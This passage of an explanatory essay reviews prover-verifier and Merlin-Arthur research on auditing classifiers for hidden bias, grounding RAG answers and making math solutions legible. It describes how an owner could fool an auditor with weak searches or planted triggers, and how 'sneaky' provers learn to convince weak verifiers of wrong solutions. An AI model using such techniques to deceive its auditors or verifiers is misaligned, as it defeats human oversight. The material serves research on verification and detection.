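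Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that if a pair is trained to discriminate in secret, either the bias becomes visible, Morgana can exploit the code, or completeness drops. The experiment supports this. Their claim that the discrimination ceases at a completeness of 0.45, because this is close to chance, seems too strong. If 0.45 is the rate for the worse class, as in their definition, Arthur answers "man" for at least 45 percent of men. They required a soundness of at least 90 percent, so Morgana could get him to answer "man" for at most 10 percent of women. An employer that hired only when Arthur answered "man" would still accept men at least four and a half times as often as women. The evidence for these decisions would be entries that differ between men and women, and the auditor could see those entries.

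The trick that fools LIME and SHAP doesn't work here either. Merlin and Morgana select only from real records, so Arthur's behaviour on artificial ones doesn't affect the audit.

### When a proxy is available

In the appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment with "marital status" and "relationship" restored. Without soundness, Merlin used the same entries as before. With soundness and the lower penalty, it again sent "sex". But at β = 10, completeness rose to 0.71, from 0.45 in the original experiment, mostly because Merlin sent "relationship".

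The possible values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife", so the entry often reveals a person's sex and can serve as a proxy (a stand-in) for it. Morgana can rarely use a good proxy to mislead the classifier, because hardly any woman's record contains "husband". The researchers note that this agrees with their theory, which guarantees that the selected features are informative, but not that they are acceptable.

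"Husband" is easy to recognise as a proxy for sex, but an auditor might overlook a less obvious one, such as a sports club or a particular university. The auditor can look for such proxies by taking each feature that Merlin sends and calculating what fraction of the people who have it are men. This is the same calculation as for precision, with sex in place of the hiring decision.

### How an audit would work

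Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the law could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, for example in hiring. Wäldchen makes the same proposal in the 2023 paper on deceptive selection. In outline, the audit would work like this:

1. The owner gives the auditor access to Arthur, along with past decisions and the feature that Merlin sent for each.
2. The auditor treats every past decision as the correct label. Completeness is then perfect by definition, because Merlin's features led to those decisions.
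3. The auditor runs a Morgana of their own on the same files, searching for features that make Arthur reverse a decision. The share of files on which this fails is the soundness.
4. If soundness is high, the auditor inspects Merlin's features for protected attributes, such as sex or race, and for proxies.

The audit uses the employer's past decisions as labels, so it examines what those decisions were based on, not whether the employer chose good people. Suppose the employer accepted half of the applicants, soundness is 95 percent, and κ and α are both 1. Merlin's features then have an average precision of at least 0.95, so the features behind "accept" occur mostly in the files of applicants the employer accepted.

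The proposal leaves some practical matters open. Arthur may have answered "don't know" for some applicants, and the auditor needs to find out what happened to them. The owner might also show the auditor one Arthur and use another, so the auditor can feed the recorded features to Arthur again and check that it makes the same decisions.

Hiring rates are enough to catch an employer that accepts only men, without a Merlin-Arthur classifier. The selected features become useful when an employer hires men and women at different rates but offers an innocent explanation, such as experience.

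### An auditor who searches less than the owner

The audit depends on how well the auditor's Morgana searches. Suppose Merlin may send any ten words from a 200-word application, which allows about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> selections. Suppose also that the owner has built Arthur to follow an arbitrary rule that has nothing to do with the application's content. Arthur answers "accept" to one selection in a million, "reject" to another one in a million, and "don't know" to the rest.

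Merlin tries ten million selections per application and almost always finds one that means "accept" for a man or "reject" for a woman. The auditor's Morgana tries only 10,000, so it succeeds about 1 percent of the time and measured soundness is 99 percent. A Morgana that also tried ten million selections would fool Arthur on nearly every application.

The relative success rate α, which compares Morgana's success with Merlin's, is about 0.01 here. An auditor who assumed that α was 1 would calculate a precision of at least 0.99. With the true α and a κ of 1, the lower bound on precision is 0.5, which guarantees no information.

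The auditor can try to match the owner's search, but may not know how much computing power the owner used. The auditor can also demand the owner's Merlin and run it with the wrong label. Wäldchen and colleagues do this in their formula for estimating soundness from a test set, where Morgana is Merlin with the opposite label. But Merlin receives the whole file, so a dishonest owner could train it to search badly whenever the label doesn't match the applicant's sex.

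Even equal computing power isn't enough if Merlin doesn't need to search, as in the bright-pixel example. An owner who designs Arthur and Merlin together could build in a similar shortcut.

Testing on a sample of files also has limits. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many labelled examples it takes to prove that a model always behaves as intended. It shows that in threshold circuits, a simplified mathematical model of neural networks, one extra gate can detect a chosen pattern of *t* bits and change the output only when that pattern is present. Ruling out every such circuit takes at least 2<sup>t</sup> examples, which is more than a billion for a 30-bit pattern.

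An owner could use a trigger like this to reject a few particular people. The bound on average precision wouldn't rule this out, because a handful of cases barely changes an average. But the result assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs, so an auditor who can inspect Arthur's weights may do better.

### How hard is it to find deceptive features?

A perfect Morgana removes the problem of a weak search, but Merlin and the classifier can still keep both rates high with uninformative features if the dataset has a high asymmetric feature correlation (κ), as the fish-and-fruit images do. Wäldchen asked how hard it is for them to find such features, that is, to make Merlin's average precision as low as possible while keeping both rates above fixed limits.

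The paper proves that this is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm solves it for every dataset unless P = NP. The proof shows that a method that always solves it could also solve the densest-*k*-subgraph problem, which is known to be hard. That problem is to choose *k* points from a network of points joined by lines, with as many lines between the chosen points as possible.

Take a network with 100 points and 100 lines, and let *k* be 10. The proof turns it into a dataset as follows:

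- Each point becomes a rejected applicant.
- Each line becomes two accepted applicants, who share two features.
- The honest feature occurs only in the files of those two accepted applicants, so its precision is 1.
- The worthless feature also occurs in the files of the two rejected applicants at the ends of the line, so its precision is 0.5.

The completeness limit requires Merlin to convince Arthur for every accepted applicant. The soundness limit allows Morgana to succeed on at most ten of the 100 rejected ones. If Merlin sends the worthless feature for a line, Arthur has to accept it, and Morgana can then use it on the applicants at both ends of that line. Merlin must therefore choose ten points and send worthless features only for the lines between them.

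Ten points picked at random have about one line between them, which gives an average precision of about 0.995. If the network contains ten points that are all joined to one another, they have 45 lines between them. A Merlin that finds this group can lower the average precision to 0.775. The most deceptive strategy is thus to find the ten points with the most lines between them. (The paper's formula for the loss of precision leaves out a division by the number of lines, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

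An owner may be content with a strategy that is merely close to the most deceptive one. Under a further assumption, the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, that is hard too. The conjecture concerns the difficulty of finding dense groups in random networks, and it implies that no fast algorithm can approximate the densest subgraph of *n* points to within a factor better than about *n*<sup>1/4</sup>. The construction creates up to about *n*² features. In terms of the number of features *m*, the factor for deceptive selection is therefore

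$$O\big(m^{1/8-\varepsilon}\big)$$

for any ε above zero (here just a small number, not an error rate). With 100 million features, *m*<sup>1/8</sup> is 10. If the worst possible features had a precision of 0.5, falling short by a factor of 10 would mean a precision of 0.95. This is only a rough illustration, because the theorem describes how the factor grows and not its value for a particular *m*.

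Wäldchen also considers an owner who fixes how uninformative the features should be and then tries to keep soundness as high as possible to avoid alarming an auditor. A stronger version of the conjecture gives a factor of about *m*<sup>1/4</sup> for this problem.

### Why a particular dataset may still be unsafe

NP-hardness means that no fast method works on every dataset, but a particular dataset may still be easy to audit. In the fish-and-fruit images, for example, the deceptive strategy is obvious. Wäldchen makes the same point about classification, which is also NP-hard in the worst case, although neural networks classify real photographs very well.

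An auditor can work out the precision of the features that Arthur accepts as a group, but not the average precision of the individual features. The loss of precision can be up to about *m* times as large for the individual features as for the group, but the theorem shows only that a factor of about *m*<sup>1/8</sup> is hard to recover. The paper nevertheless concludes that Merlin's features will be far from uninformative, which doesn't follow for a dataset where recovery happens to be easy.

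Moreover, the theorem is about finding a deceptive set of features in a dataset that somebody else supplies. An employer that designs its own application form may be able to plant such a set, and then it would not need to find one.

Wäldchen suggests strengthening the result by proving that deception is hard on average, not just in the worst case, or by studying how features are distributed in real datasets. For now, the theorem offers some reassurance that the selector and classifier won't find a deceptive strategy by accident, but less that their owner hasn't prepared one.

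### Informative, causal and lawful

Even if Merlin's features are informative, something else may have caused the decision. Consider an invented example with 1,000 applicants, in which κ and α are both 1:

| Applicants | What the file contains | What Merlin sends | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 men and women | Long experience | Experience | Accept |
| 450 men and women | A gap in employment | Gap | Reject |
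| 50 men | Both | Experience | Accept |
| 50 women | Both | Gap | Reject |

Each decision comes with a respectable reason, even though sex decided the outcome for the 100 applicants whose files contain both features. Completeness is 100 percent, and soundness is 90 percent because Morgana can reverse the decision only for these 100 applicants. Long experience occurs in 500 accepted files and 50 rejected ones, so its precision is 0.91, exactly what the bound guarantees.

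Merlin could hide the real reason for a decision because it sees the whole file, and an auditor who reads only the features it sends would miss that reason. The files on which Morgana succeeds would reveal it, because all the men among them got the job and none of the women did. Those files are worth checking even when soundness is high.

Another causal question is whether a feature has anything to do with being good at the job. Precision doesn't measure this, just as it didn't for the watermark on the dogs. Both papers cite work by Chang and others on adapting this kind of game to find causal features.

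Whether an employer may use a feature is a separate question. "Relationship" is informative about sex, and a classifier may really base its decisions on it, but that isn't enough to determine whether using it is unlawful discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues leave that judgement to society.

*Article 86* of the AI Act (official text, AI Act Service Desk) lets people demand an explanation from an organisation that used certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision clearly and meaningfully. This right has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date that the Council of the EU (2026) kept in its amendments to the Act. However, the rules that classify these systems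 as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so it is uncertain how much the right covers before then.

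## Can the same training tie a language model's answer to its evidence?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question. A language model then receives the question and these passages, called the context, and writes an answer.

The model can ignore the context and answer from memory or guess, and a reader can't tell which it did. Training often encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025) explains that the later stages of training penalise "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

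Deiseroth and colleagues adapted the Merlin-Arthur game to this problem in December 2025 and revised their paper in January 2026. Arthur is the language model, and the selectors hide parts of the context. Arthur can abstain by writing "Reject".

### One question, three contexts

In an illustration by Deiseroth and colleagues, a buyer discovers a defect in a delivery and sends the supplier a signed letter about it 15 working days later. The question is whether the buyer gave notice soon enough. The answer is no, because the contract requires notice within 10 working days. Another clause requires notice in writing, and the signed letter meets that requirement.

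To choose what to hide, the selectors need an estimate of how much each part of the contract affects Arthur's answer. A context of 40 sentences has more than a trillion possible selections, too many to try. The researchers instead use AtMan, a method some of them had developed earlier. It hides one unit at a time, either a sentence or a token (a word or part of a word), and records how Arthur's probabilities change, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of units. AtMan hides a unit by blocking the model's attention to it, which leaves no gap or placeholder to show that something is missing.

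Suppose the context has five sentences. The probabilities below are invented:

| Hidden sentence | "No" (correct) | "Reject" | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice within ten working days | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Notice in writing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Payment within 30 days | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Free replacement of defective goods | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| German law applies | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

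In training, each selector hides 60 percent of the units, which is three sentences here. Merlin hides the three with the highest values in the "No" column, and Morgana hides the three with the highest values in the last column. Arthur then trains on three versions of the same question:

| Version | What Arthur can read | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All five sentences | "No" |
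| Merlin's | The ten-day deadline and the governing law | "No" |
| Morgana's | The rule on written notice and the payment term | "No" or "Reject" |

Given Morgana's version, an untrained model may answer "yes" because the letter meets the only visible rule about notices. A model that has learned to check for evidence should refuse to answer, because no remaining sentence sets a deadline for the notice.

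Because AtMan hides the units one at a time, it can miss evidence that appears twice. If two clauses stated the deadline, hiding either one would change little, and Morgana might leave both visible. Deiseroth and colleagues report that AtMan's selections closely match those of an exhaustive search, though that search can only have covered fairly short contexts.

### What the loss rewards

Arthur isn't told who prepared a context. With *A* for Arthur's probabilities, the loss is

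$$\tfrac14 L_{\text{original}} + \tfrac12 L_{\text{Merlin}} + \tfrac14 L_{\text{Morgana}}$$

The first two terms are −log *A*(correct) on their respective contexts. The third is

$$L_{\text{Morgana}} = -\tfrac12 \log A(\text{correct}) - \tfrac12 \log A(\text{reject})$$

Deiseroth and colleagues accept the correct answer here because Morgana sometimes fails to remove all the evidence. If they accepted only refusals, Arthur might learn to refuse whenever any text was missing.

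The original Morgana loss depends only on the sum of these two probabilities, so Arthur can minimise it by abstaining with certainty. This version is lowest when each probability is one half. Suppose the deadline is hidden and the remaining text makes "no" 70 percent likely. If such contexts come only from Morgana, Arthur does best to give "Reject" a probability of 0.50, "no" 0.35 and "yes" 0.15. A system that always outputs the most probable response would correctly refuse, but one that samples from these probabilities would guess half the time. The loss also rewards Arthur for memorising answers to training questions, because they lower it even when the evidence is missing.

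Both selectors use AtMan instead of a trained network. AtMan probes the current Arthur at each step, so Morgana can't fall behind Arthur as the U-Nets did in the image experiments. For the smallest model, an ordinary training step took about 6 seconds. Choosing sentence masks added 3 seconds, and choosing token masks added 22. The two kinds of mask gave similar accuracy, completeness and soundness, but sentence masks did better at keeping the annotated evidence in Merlin's contexts.

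### Fewer wrong answers when the evidence is missing

The researchers trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, for 200 steps each. They used three question datasets. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about single passages, some of them unanswerable. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several sentences, and TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with noisy search results.

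They compared each trained model with the instructed version (the model as released) and with a version given ordinary fine-tuning on the original contexts. They prompted every version to answer "Reject" if the context didn't contain the answer. The table gives soundness in percent, counting only questions that the model answers correctly with the full context.

| Dataset | Model | Instructed | Ordinary fine-tuning | Merlin-Arthur training |
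|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | Llama 1B | 89 | 84 | 96 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Llama 3B | 83 | 78 | 97 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Qwen 4B | 92 | 84 | 98 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 1B | 35 | 26 | 90 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3B | 51 | 28 | 92 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen 4B | 39 | 24 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 1B | 95 | 91 | 91 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3B | 62 | 95 | 93 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 4B | 91 | 92 | 85 |

The gain is largest on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on this dataset never rewards a refusal, and made the models more likely to answer without evidence. Training with the game led them to refuse without any questions labelled as unanswerable, which is useful for a company whose documents lack such labels. Completeness was lower, at 90–94 percent compared with 98–99 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on full contexts stayed within three points of ordinary fine-tuning on all three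 datasets.

On TriviaQA, the game did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen did seven points worse. Both TriviaQA and SQuAD2.0 include questions for which "Reject" is the correct answer. Models that often refuse get many of these questions right and are hard to mislead on them, which may be why most of the instructed models already had high soundness on these datasets.

The first version of the paper said in summary that wrong answers fell by 40 to 70 points compared with the instructed models and by 10 to 25 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In the revised table, the 40-to-70 range fits only HotpotQA and the 10-to-25 range fits only SQuAD2.0, though the summary may refer to all questions instead of those the model gets right.

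The researchers also varied how much of the context they hid. Before training, the correct answer became more probable again as Morgana's mask approached 100 percent, because the models answered from memory. After training, this rise disappeared, which suggests that the models had learned to refuse when they had no context.

It is unclear how much of this depends on Morgana's choices. Pairing each question with an unrelated passage, or hiding sentences at random, could also create unanswerable questions without needing labels. The paper doesn't compare a model trained through the game with one trained on such examples.

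### A test on a legal case file

Deiseroth and colleagues later tried the method on the planning file for a German hydrogen pipeline. They wrote 100 questions, each about whether the facts in the file meet one condition of a legal rule. The file doesn't settle 22 of them.

The Arthur in this test was an internal model with 30 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on very different data using reinforcement learning, rewarding it for answering correctly when given the original context or Merlin's and for refusing when given Morgana's. It refused to answer 20 of the 22 unsettled questions, while the same model trained without the game refused 11. Among the commercial models the researchers queried in August 2026, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8 each refused 16, and Opus 5 refused 6.

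Across all 100 questions, the model trained with the game gave 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15. But Opus 4.8 had the highest overall accuracy, so the trained model must have refused at least ten of the 78 questions that can be answered from the file. Each system was asked each question once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Training the retriever

The masked contexts can also help to train the retriever, which ranks documents by how similar their encodings are to the question's. Deiseroth and colleagues gave it Merlin's contexts as examples of useful documents if Arthur had answered correctly from them. Morgana's served as examples of useless ones if Arthur had refused or answered wrongly. (The printed algorithm requires a refusal and a wrong answer at once, so it would never use any of Morgana's contexts.)

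This retriever ranked the right document first more often than one trained on ordinary examples, by 3 to 8 percentage points depending on the dataset. On SQuAD2.0, using both selectors' contexts worked better than using Morgana's alone.

Two features of the test make it hard to know how much a working system would gain. The original retriever was already close to the best possible score, so the researchers weakened it by resetting the last two of its 12 layers. They also averaged the results over three test sets, two of which included randomly masked documents as wrong choices, which gave an advantage to a retriever trained on masked documents.

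### The Explained Information Fraction

The researchers wanted to express the game's guarantee as a share of everything the model knows about the answer. They start from the lower bound on precision, with κ and α set to 1 and the classes balanced:

$$P = 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\varepsilon_s}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s}$$

The Explained Information Fraction (EIF) divides the information guaranteed at this precision by the information in the model's ordinary answers, where *C* is accuracy with the full context and *H* is the entropy formula:

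$$\text{EIF} = \frac{1 - H(P)}{1 - H(C)}$$

In the paper's example, completeness and soundness are both 80 percent, which guarantees 0.03 bits. An accuracy of 70 percent corresponds to 0.12 bits, so the EIF is about 0.25.

This ratio's denominator is smaller for a less accurate model, which can push the ratio above 1, the maximum for a share. If completeness and soundness are both 90 percent but accuracy is only 60 percent, the EIF is 9.6.

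The conditional EIF avoids this by counting only questions the model answers correctly with the full context. Accuracy on those questions is 100 percent by definition, so the denominator is 1 and the score is 1 − *H*(*P*), computed from the error rates on the same questions.

On HotpotQA, the conditional EIF was 0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.31 to 0.37 after the game, which is roughly what the formula gives for the measured error rates. On TriviaQA, the published scores don't match the formula:

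| TriviaQA | Published, ordinary fine-tuning | Published, Merlin-Arthur | From the formula, ordinary fine-tuning | From the formula, Merlin-Arthur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3B | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The formula gives almost the same score before and after the game for the two Llama models, and a lower score after the game for Qwen. The paper doesn't explain why its published scores differ from these. The definition uses the worse of two classes, so if the table of error rates contains averages, the published scores would be lower than the calculated ones. But that can't explain why Qwen's published score after the game is higher.

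### A perfect score without reading

A model that had memorised the answer to every test question and ignored the context would answer correctly on both Merlin's and Morgana's contexts. A correct answer on Morgana's contexts counts as sound, so completeness and soundness would both be 100 percent and the conditional EIF would be 1. That score would imply that the answers came entirely from the document, although the model never used it.

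This couldn't happen with the image classifier, because Arthur received only the selected feature. A language model also receives the question, which neither selector can hide, and if it has memorised the relevant fact, it can answer from the question alone.

Deiseroth and colleagues later adopted a stricter definition of soundness, under which only a refusal counts as correct on Morgana's contexts. A memorising model ignores the context, so it can't answer a question for Merlin and refuse the same question for Morgana, and its completeness and soundness can't add up to more than 100 percent. A higher total on answerable questions is good evidence that the context affects the response. But Arthur also loses credit for answering from evidence that Morgana failed to hide.

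The later results cover five question collections and add a model with 32 billion parameters. When the context was insufficient, wrong answers fell by up to 35 points compared with the instructed models and by 18 to 20 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The conditional EIF was 0.55 to 0.6 in five of six dataset settings.

### Which bit is the score a share of?

Deiseroth and colleagues interpret such a score as proof that more than half of what the model does on these questions comes from the context. The theorem doesn't support this interpretation, even with strict soundness.

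The original theorem is about two classes of inputs, such as images of boats and islands, and the bit is an observer's uncertainty about which class an image belongs to. A language model can produce countless different answers, so the researchers sort them into right and wrong and treat this as a two-class problem with one bit of uncertainty. But this sorts Arthur's answers rather than the inputs, so the dataset has no "wrong" class of questions. The proof relies on how often Merlin's features occur in the other class of inputs, which doesn't exist here.

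This is easier to see with the conditional EIF, which keeps only questions that Arthur answers correctly. Whether the full-context answer is right is then certain, so there are zero bits to explain instead of one. The conditional EIF is a reasonable summary of two error rates, since it rises when either of them falls, but it isn't a lower bound on the information that came from the document.

Even if someone fixed this by defining proper classes, the bound would still need values for κ and α. Deiseroth and colleagues assume that both are about 1 but don't measure them. They argue that strongly skewed data is unlikely in question answering, and that Merlin and Morgana search equally well because both use AtMan. But with token masks, a passage of 200 tokens allows about 10<sup>57</sup> selections, so the number of features places no useful limit on κ.

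A weak Morgana can make the soundness score too high or too low, although Deiseroth and colleagues write that it can only make the score too low. Under the paper's original definition of soundness, it can only make the score too high, because every attack that Morgana misses makes Arthur look sounder. Under the strict definition, the direction of the error depends on Morgana's mistake. If Morgana leaves the ten-day deadline visible, Arthur correctly answers "no" and loses credit, so the score is too low. If Morgana hides both the deadline and the clause on written notice, nothing is left that could lead Arthur to answer, so the score is too high.

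### Questions the score leaves out

The conditional score excludes every question that the model gets wrong with the full context. After the game, Llama 1B answered 57 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so the other 43 percent are left out. Some of those are probably confident wrong answers, which users most need to know about. The instructed version was right on only 27 percent, so the two scores being compared come from different sets of questions.

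This Merlin, like the optimiser in the image experiments, needs the correct answer, so it can't prepare the context for a new question. A deployed Arthur has to read whatever the retriever returns, including distracting sentences that Merlin would have removed.

Deiseroth and colleagues calculate this number from error rates over a whole test set, so it can't distinguish a grounded answer from a lucky guess, though they suggest that a number like it can apply to a single answer after the fact. To check a single answer, one could run AtMan with Arthur's own answer in place of the correct one. If hiding the ten-day clause leaves the probability of "no" unchanged, and no other clause states the deadline, Arthur probably didn't get that answer from the contract.

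## Does training against a weaker verifier make written solutions easier to check?

A selector can only send what the input contains, but a prover that writes text can also make false statements. It can write that November has 11 days, as a language model did in the experiment described below, and base the rest of a solution on that. Nothing prevents this unless the verifier notices the false step.

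The verifier also reads the whole problem, so it must be too weak to solve the problem alone, as in the game of Anil and colleagues. Otherwise, training would not reward the prover for writing steps that anyone can follow. The hope is that steps simple enough for a small model to check are also simple enough for a person.

### One prover with two roles

Kirchner and colleagues tested this on grade-school math word problems, adding 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to an existing collection. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and OpenAI disclosed only their relative size. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

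The verifier reads a problem and a solution and scores the solution. The prover is a single model instructed to write either a correct and convincing solution (the helpful role) or a wrong but convincing one (the sneaky role). The sneaky prompt presents the hidden flaw as a "study aid" for the user. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, so a right answer reached through wrong steps counts as correct.

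Write *v* for the verifier's score, and let *q* be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 otherwise. The theory puts two conditions on the prover's reward *r*:

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \quad \text{for any scores } v_1 \text{ and } v_2$$

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \quad \text{whenever } v_1 > v_2$$

Under the first condition, a solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, even if the one that doesn't is more convincing. Under the second, if two solutions both fit the role, the more convincing one gets a higher reward.

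Kirchner and colleagues prove that the theorem of Anil and colleagues about a leading verifier still holds with such a reward, again assuming that an error-free verifier exists. But a verifier that solves every problem itself and checks only the final answer would count as error-free, even if the solutions were gibberish. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, which has to come from the verifier's weakness.

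### The reward that worked in practice

The reward that Kirchner and colleagues found most effective breaks the first condition. The prover writes several solutions to the same problem, and the reward depends on how each one scores relative to their average. Here is an example with four solutions:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
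| Correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct solution in the third row earns less than the wrong one above it, because any solution with a below-average score gets −1. The prover therefore learns to prioritize being convincing over fitting its role.

The researchers also tried a reward designed to follow both conditions, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then learn to recognise the style without checking any mathematics, just as Arthur could keep using a private code if each message named its sender. With the reward in the table, the small classifier told the solutions apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance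 in the last.

Each round of training has the following steps:

1. Reset the verifier to its initial weights and train it on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. Reset the prover and train it against this verifier by reinforcement learning, in both roles. The verifier's weights stay fixed.
3. In the main runs, stop once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
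4. Add solutions from the new prover to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

In step 1, the verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. With *V* for its score and σ for the function that turns any number into a probability, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(\text{correct}) - V(\text{wrong})\big)$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores close to zero. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, so minimising it would teach the verifier to prefer wrong solutions.)

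### Did the verifier become harder to fool?

In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. This could have been a side effect of using one network for both roles, so the researchers also trained separate provers that were only sneaky, with three different rewards. After the first round, none of them managed within 8,000 steps to fool a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's compute. Until the fifth round, two of the three could still fool a verifier that had a thousandth of the compute.

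The flaws in the sneaky solutions also changed. Early on, one wrong solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one was for a problem about how many gallons of paint are needed to cover 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. It gave the quotient as 3.25 and the answer as four gallons, but the correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. GPT-4 rated short passages of the sneaky solutions, and the average rating rose over the rounds while the worst passage still scored very low. This suggests that the errors were confined to fewer places. But the solution with an 11-day November came from the same late stage as the one about paint, so the small verifier still missed some glaring errors.

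When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A large verifier may also have been able to solve the problems without reading the steps. The researchers didn't tune the training separately for each size, so poor settings may partly explain the failures.

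### Forty-five seconds per solution

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible.

The researchers measured legibility for people by giving solutions to 75 paid checkers, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was valid. The checkers couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and they saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each version of the prover. The researchers dropped four checkers who did no better than chance. The experiment produced 15,983 judgements.

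Training only for correct answers made the checkers slower and less accurate. With the game, they checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the last round, the prover was much more accurate than the initial model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, but its solutions were only about as easy to check as that model's.

The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the result doesn't show how well people catch errors meant to fool them. The evidence on that comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten checkers had a minute per solution. They caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, perhaps because the flaws became subtler. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have grown tired. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

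The same pilot included a version of the game without roles, in which the prover only tried to raise the verifier's score. Training this way made verifiers harder to fool in some respects, but people judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds. If that result holds up, a more robust verifier isn't enough to make solutions easier for people to check.

### The legibility tax

Training in the game left the prover less accurate than training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points. The prover trained in the game was right on 60 percent of problems, and the prover trained only for correctness was right on 80 percent.

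Some of this loss may come from the experiment's design. The prover worked out its answer in the same text that the verifier had to follow, so exploratory or roundabout reasoning could reduce the prover's reward. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. The loss is also measured against a prover trained until its solutions were unintelligible. Stopping that training earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible prover, though Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

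They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training a second to turn its work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built such a system.

### A separate model for the explanation

In Kim and Lee's decoupled game, the first model, the solver, learns only to get the right answer, and its weights then stay fixed. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's work and writes a new solution. It again has two roles: the faithful translator should argue convincingly for the solver's answer, and the sneaky translator for a wrong one. The sneaky translator also receives the true answer so that it can avoid it.

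Here, a translation is "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver's work, even if it doesn't identify what the solver used to reach that answer.

The solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a version of Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee also reproduced the older game with the same models. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 test problems in grade-school mathematics:

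| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Reproduction of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This is close to automatic, because the prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A program that copied the solver's work unchanged would have lost no accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, which is the important question. They also do not report how often the verifier accepts correct translations and rejects wrong ones on the test problems.

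The low score for the older game is also hard to interpret. The 35-point drop is much larger than the drop of roughly 20 points in the original experiment, and the reproduction differed from that experiment in many ways. It used other models and prompts, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and a different verifier loss. It rescaled the verifier's scores and gave the sneaky prover the true answer. It also ended in the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one.

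Kim and Lee acknowledge another possible explanation. Their solver can reason at length before the translator writes anything, while the prover in the older game has to write its proof straight away. A prover that could first reason in private might have done much better, even with one model responsible for both correctness and legibility, but the experiment doesn't include such a prover.

### Convincing translations of wrong answers

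The solver is wrong on 43 percent of the test problems, and the translator should keep the solver's answer even on those. In theory, the faithful translator then does the same job as the sneaky one, since it has to argue for a wrong answer, and a perfect verifier would reject its solution.

The training reward is meant to discourage this. When the solver is wrong and the faithful translator keeps its answer, an above-average score from the verifier becomes a penalty of the same size. A below-average score or a changed answer brings a fixed penalty of 2. With four translations per problem, as in the experiment, no rescaled score can reach 2, so the translator loses least with a proof that is slightly more convincing than average and never gains by pointing out the solver's mistake.

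A user could still benefit if the translation made the mistake easier to see. A human study could measure whether it does by including only problems that the solver got wrong.

### A proof without its last step

Kim and Lee observe that the translations became shorter and more structured over eight rounds, but their example shows why this may not help the reader. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the correct total is 42 + 126 = 168.

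| Version | Last step shown | Answer |
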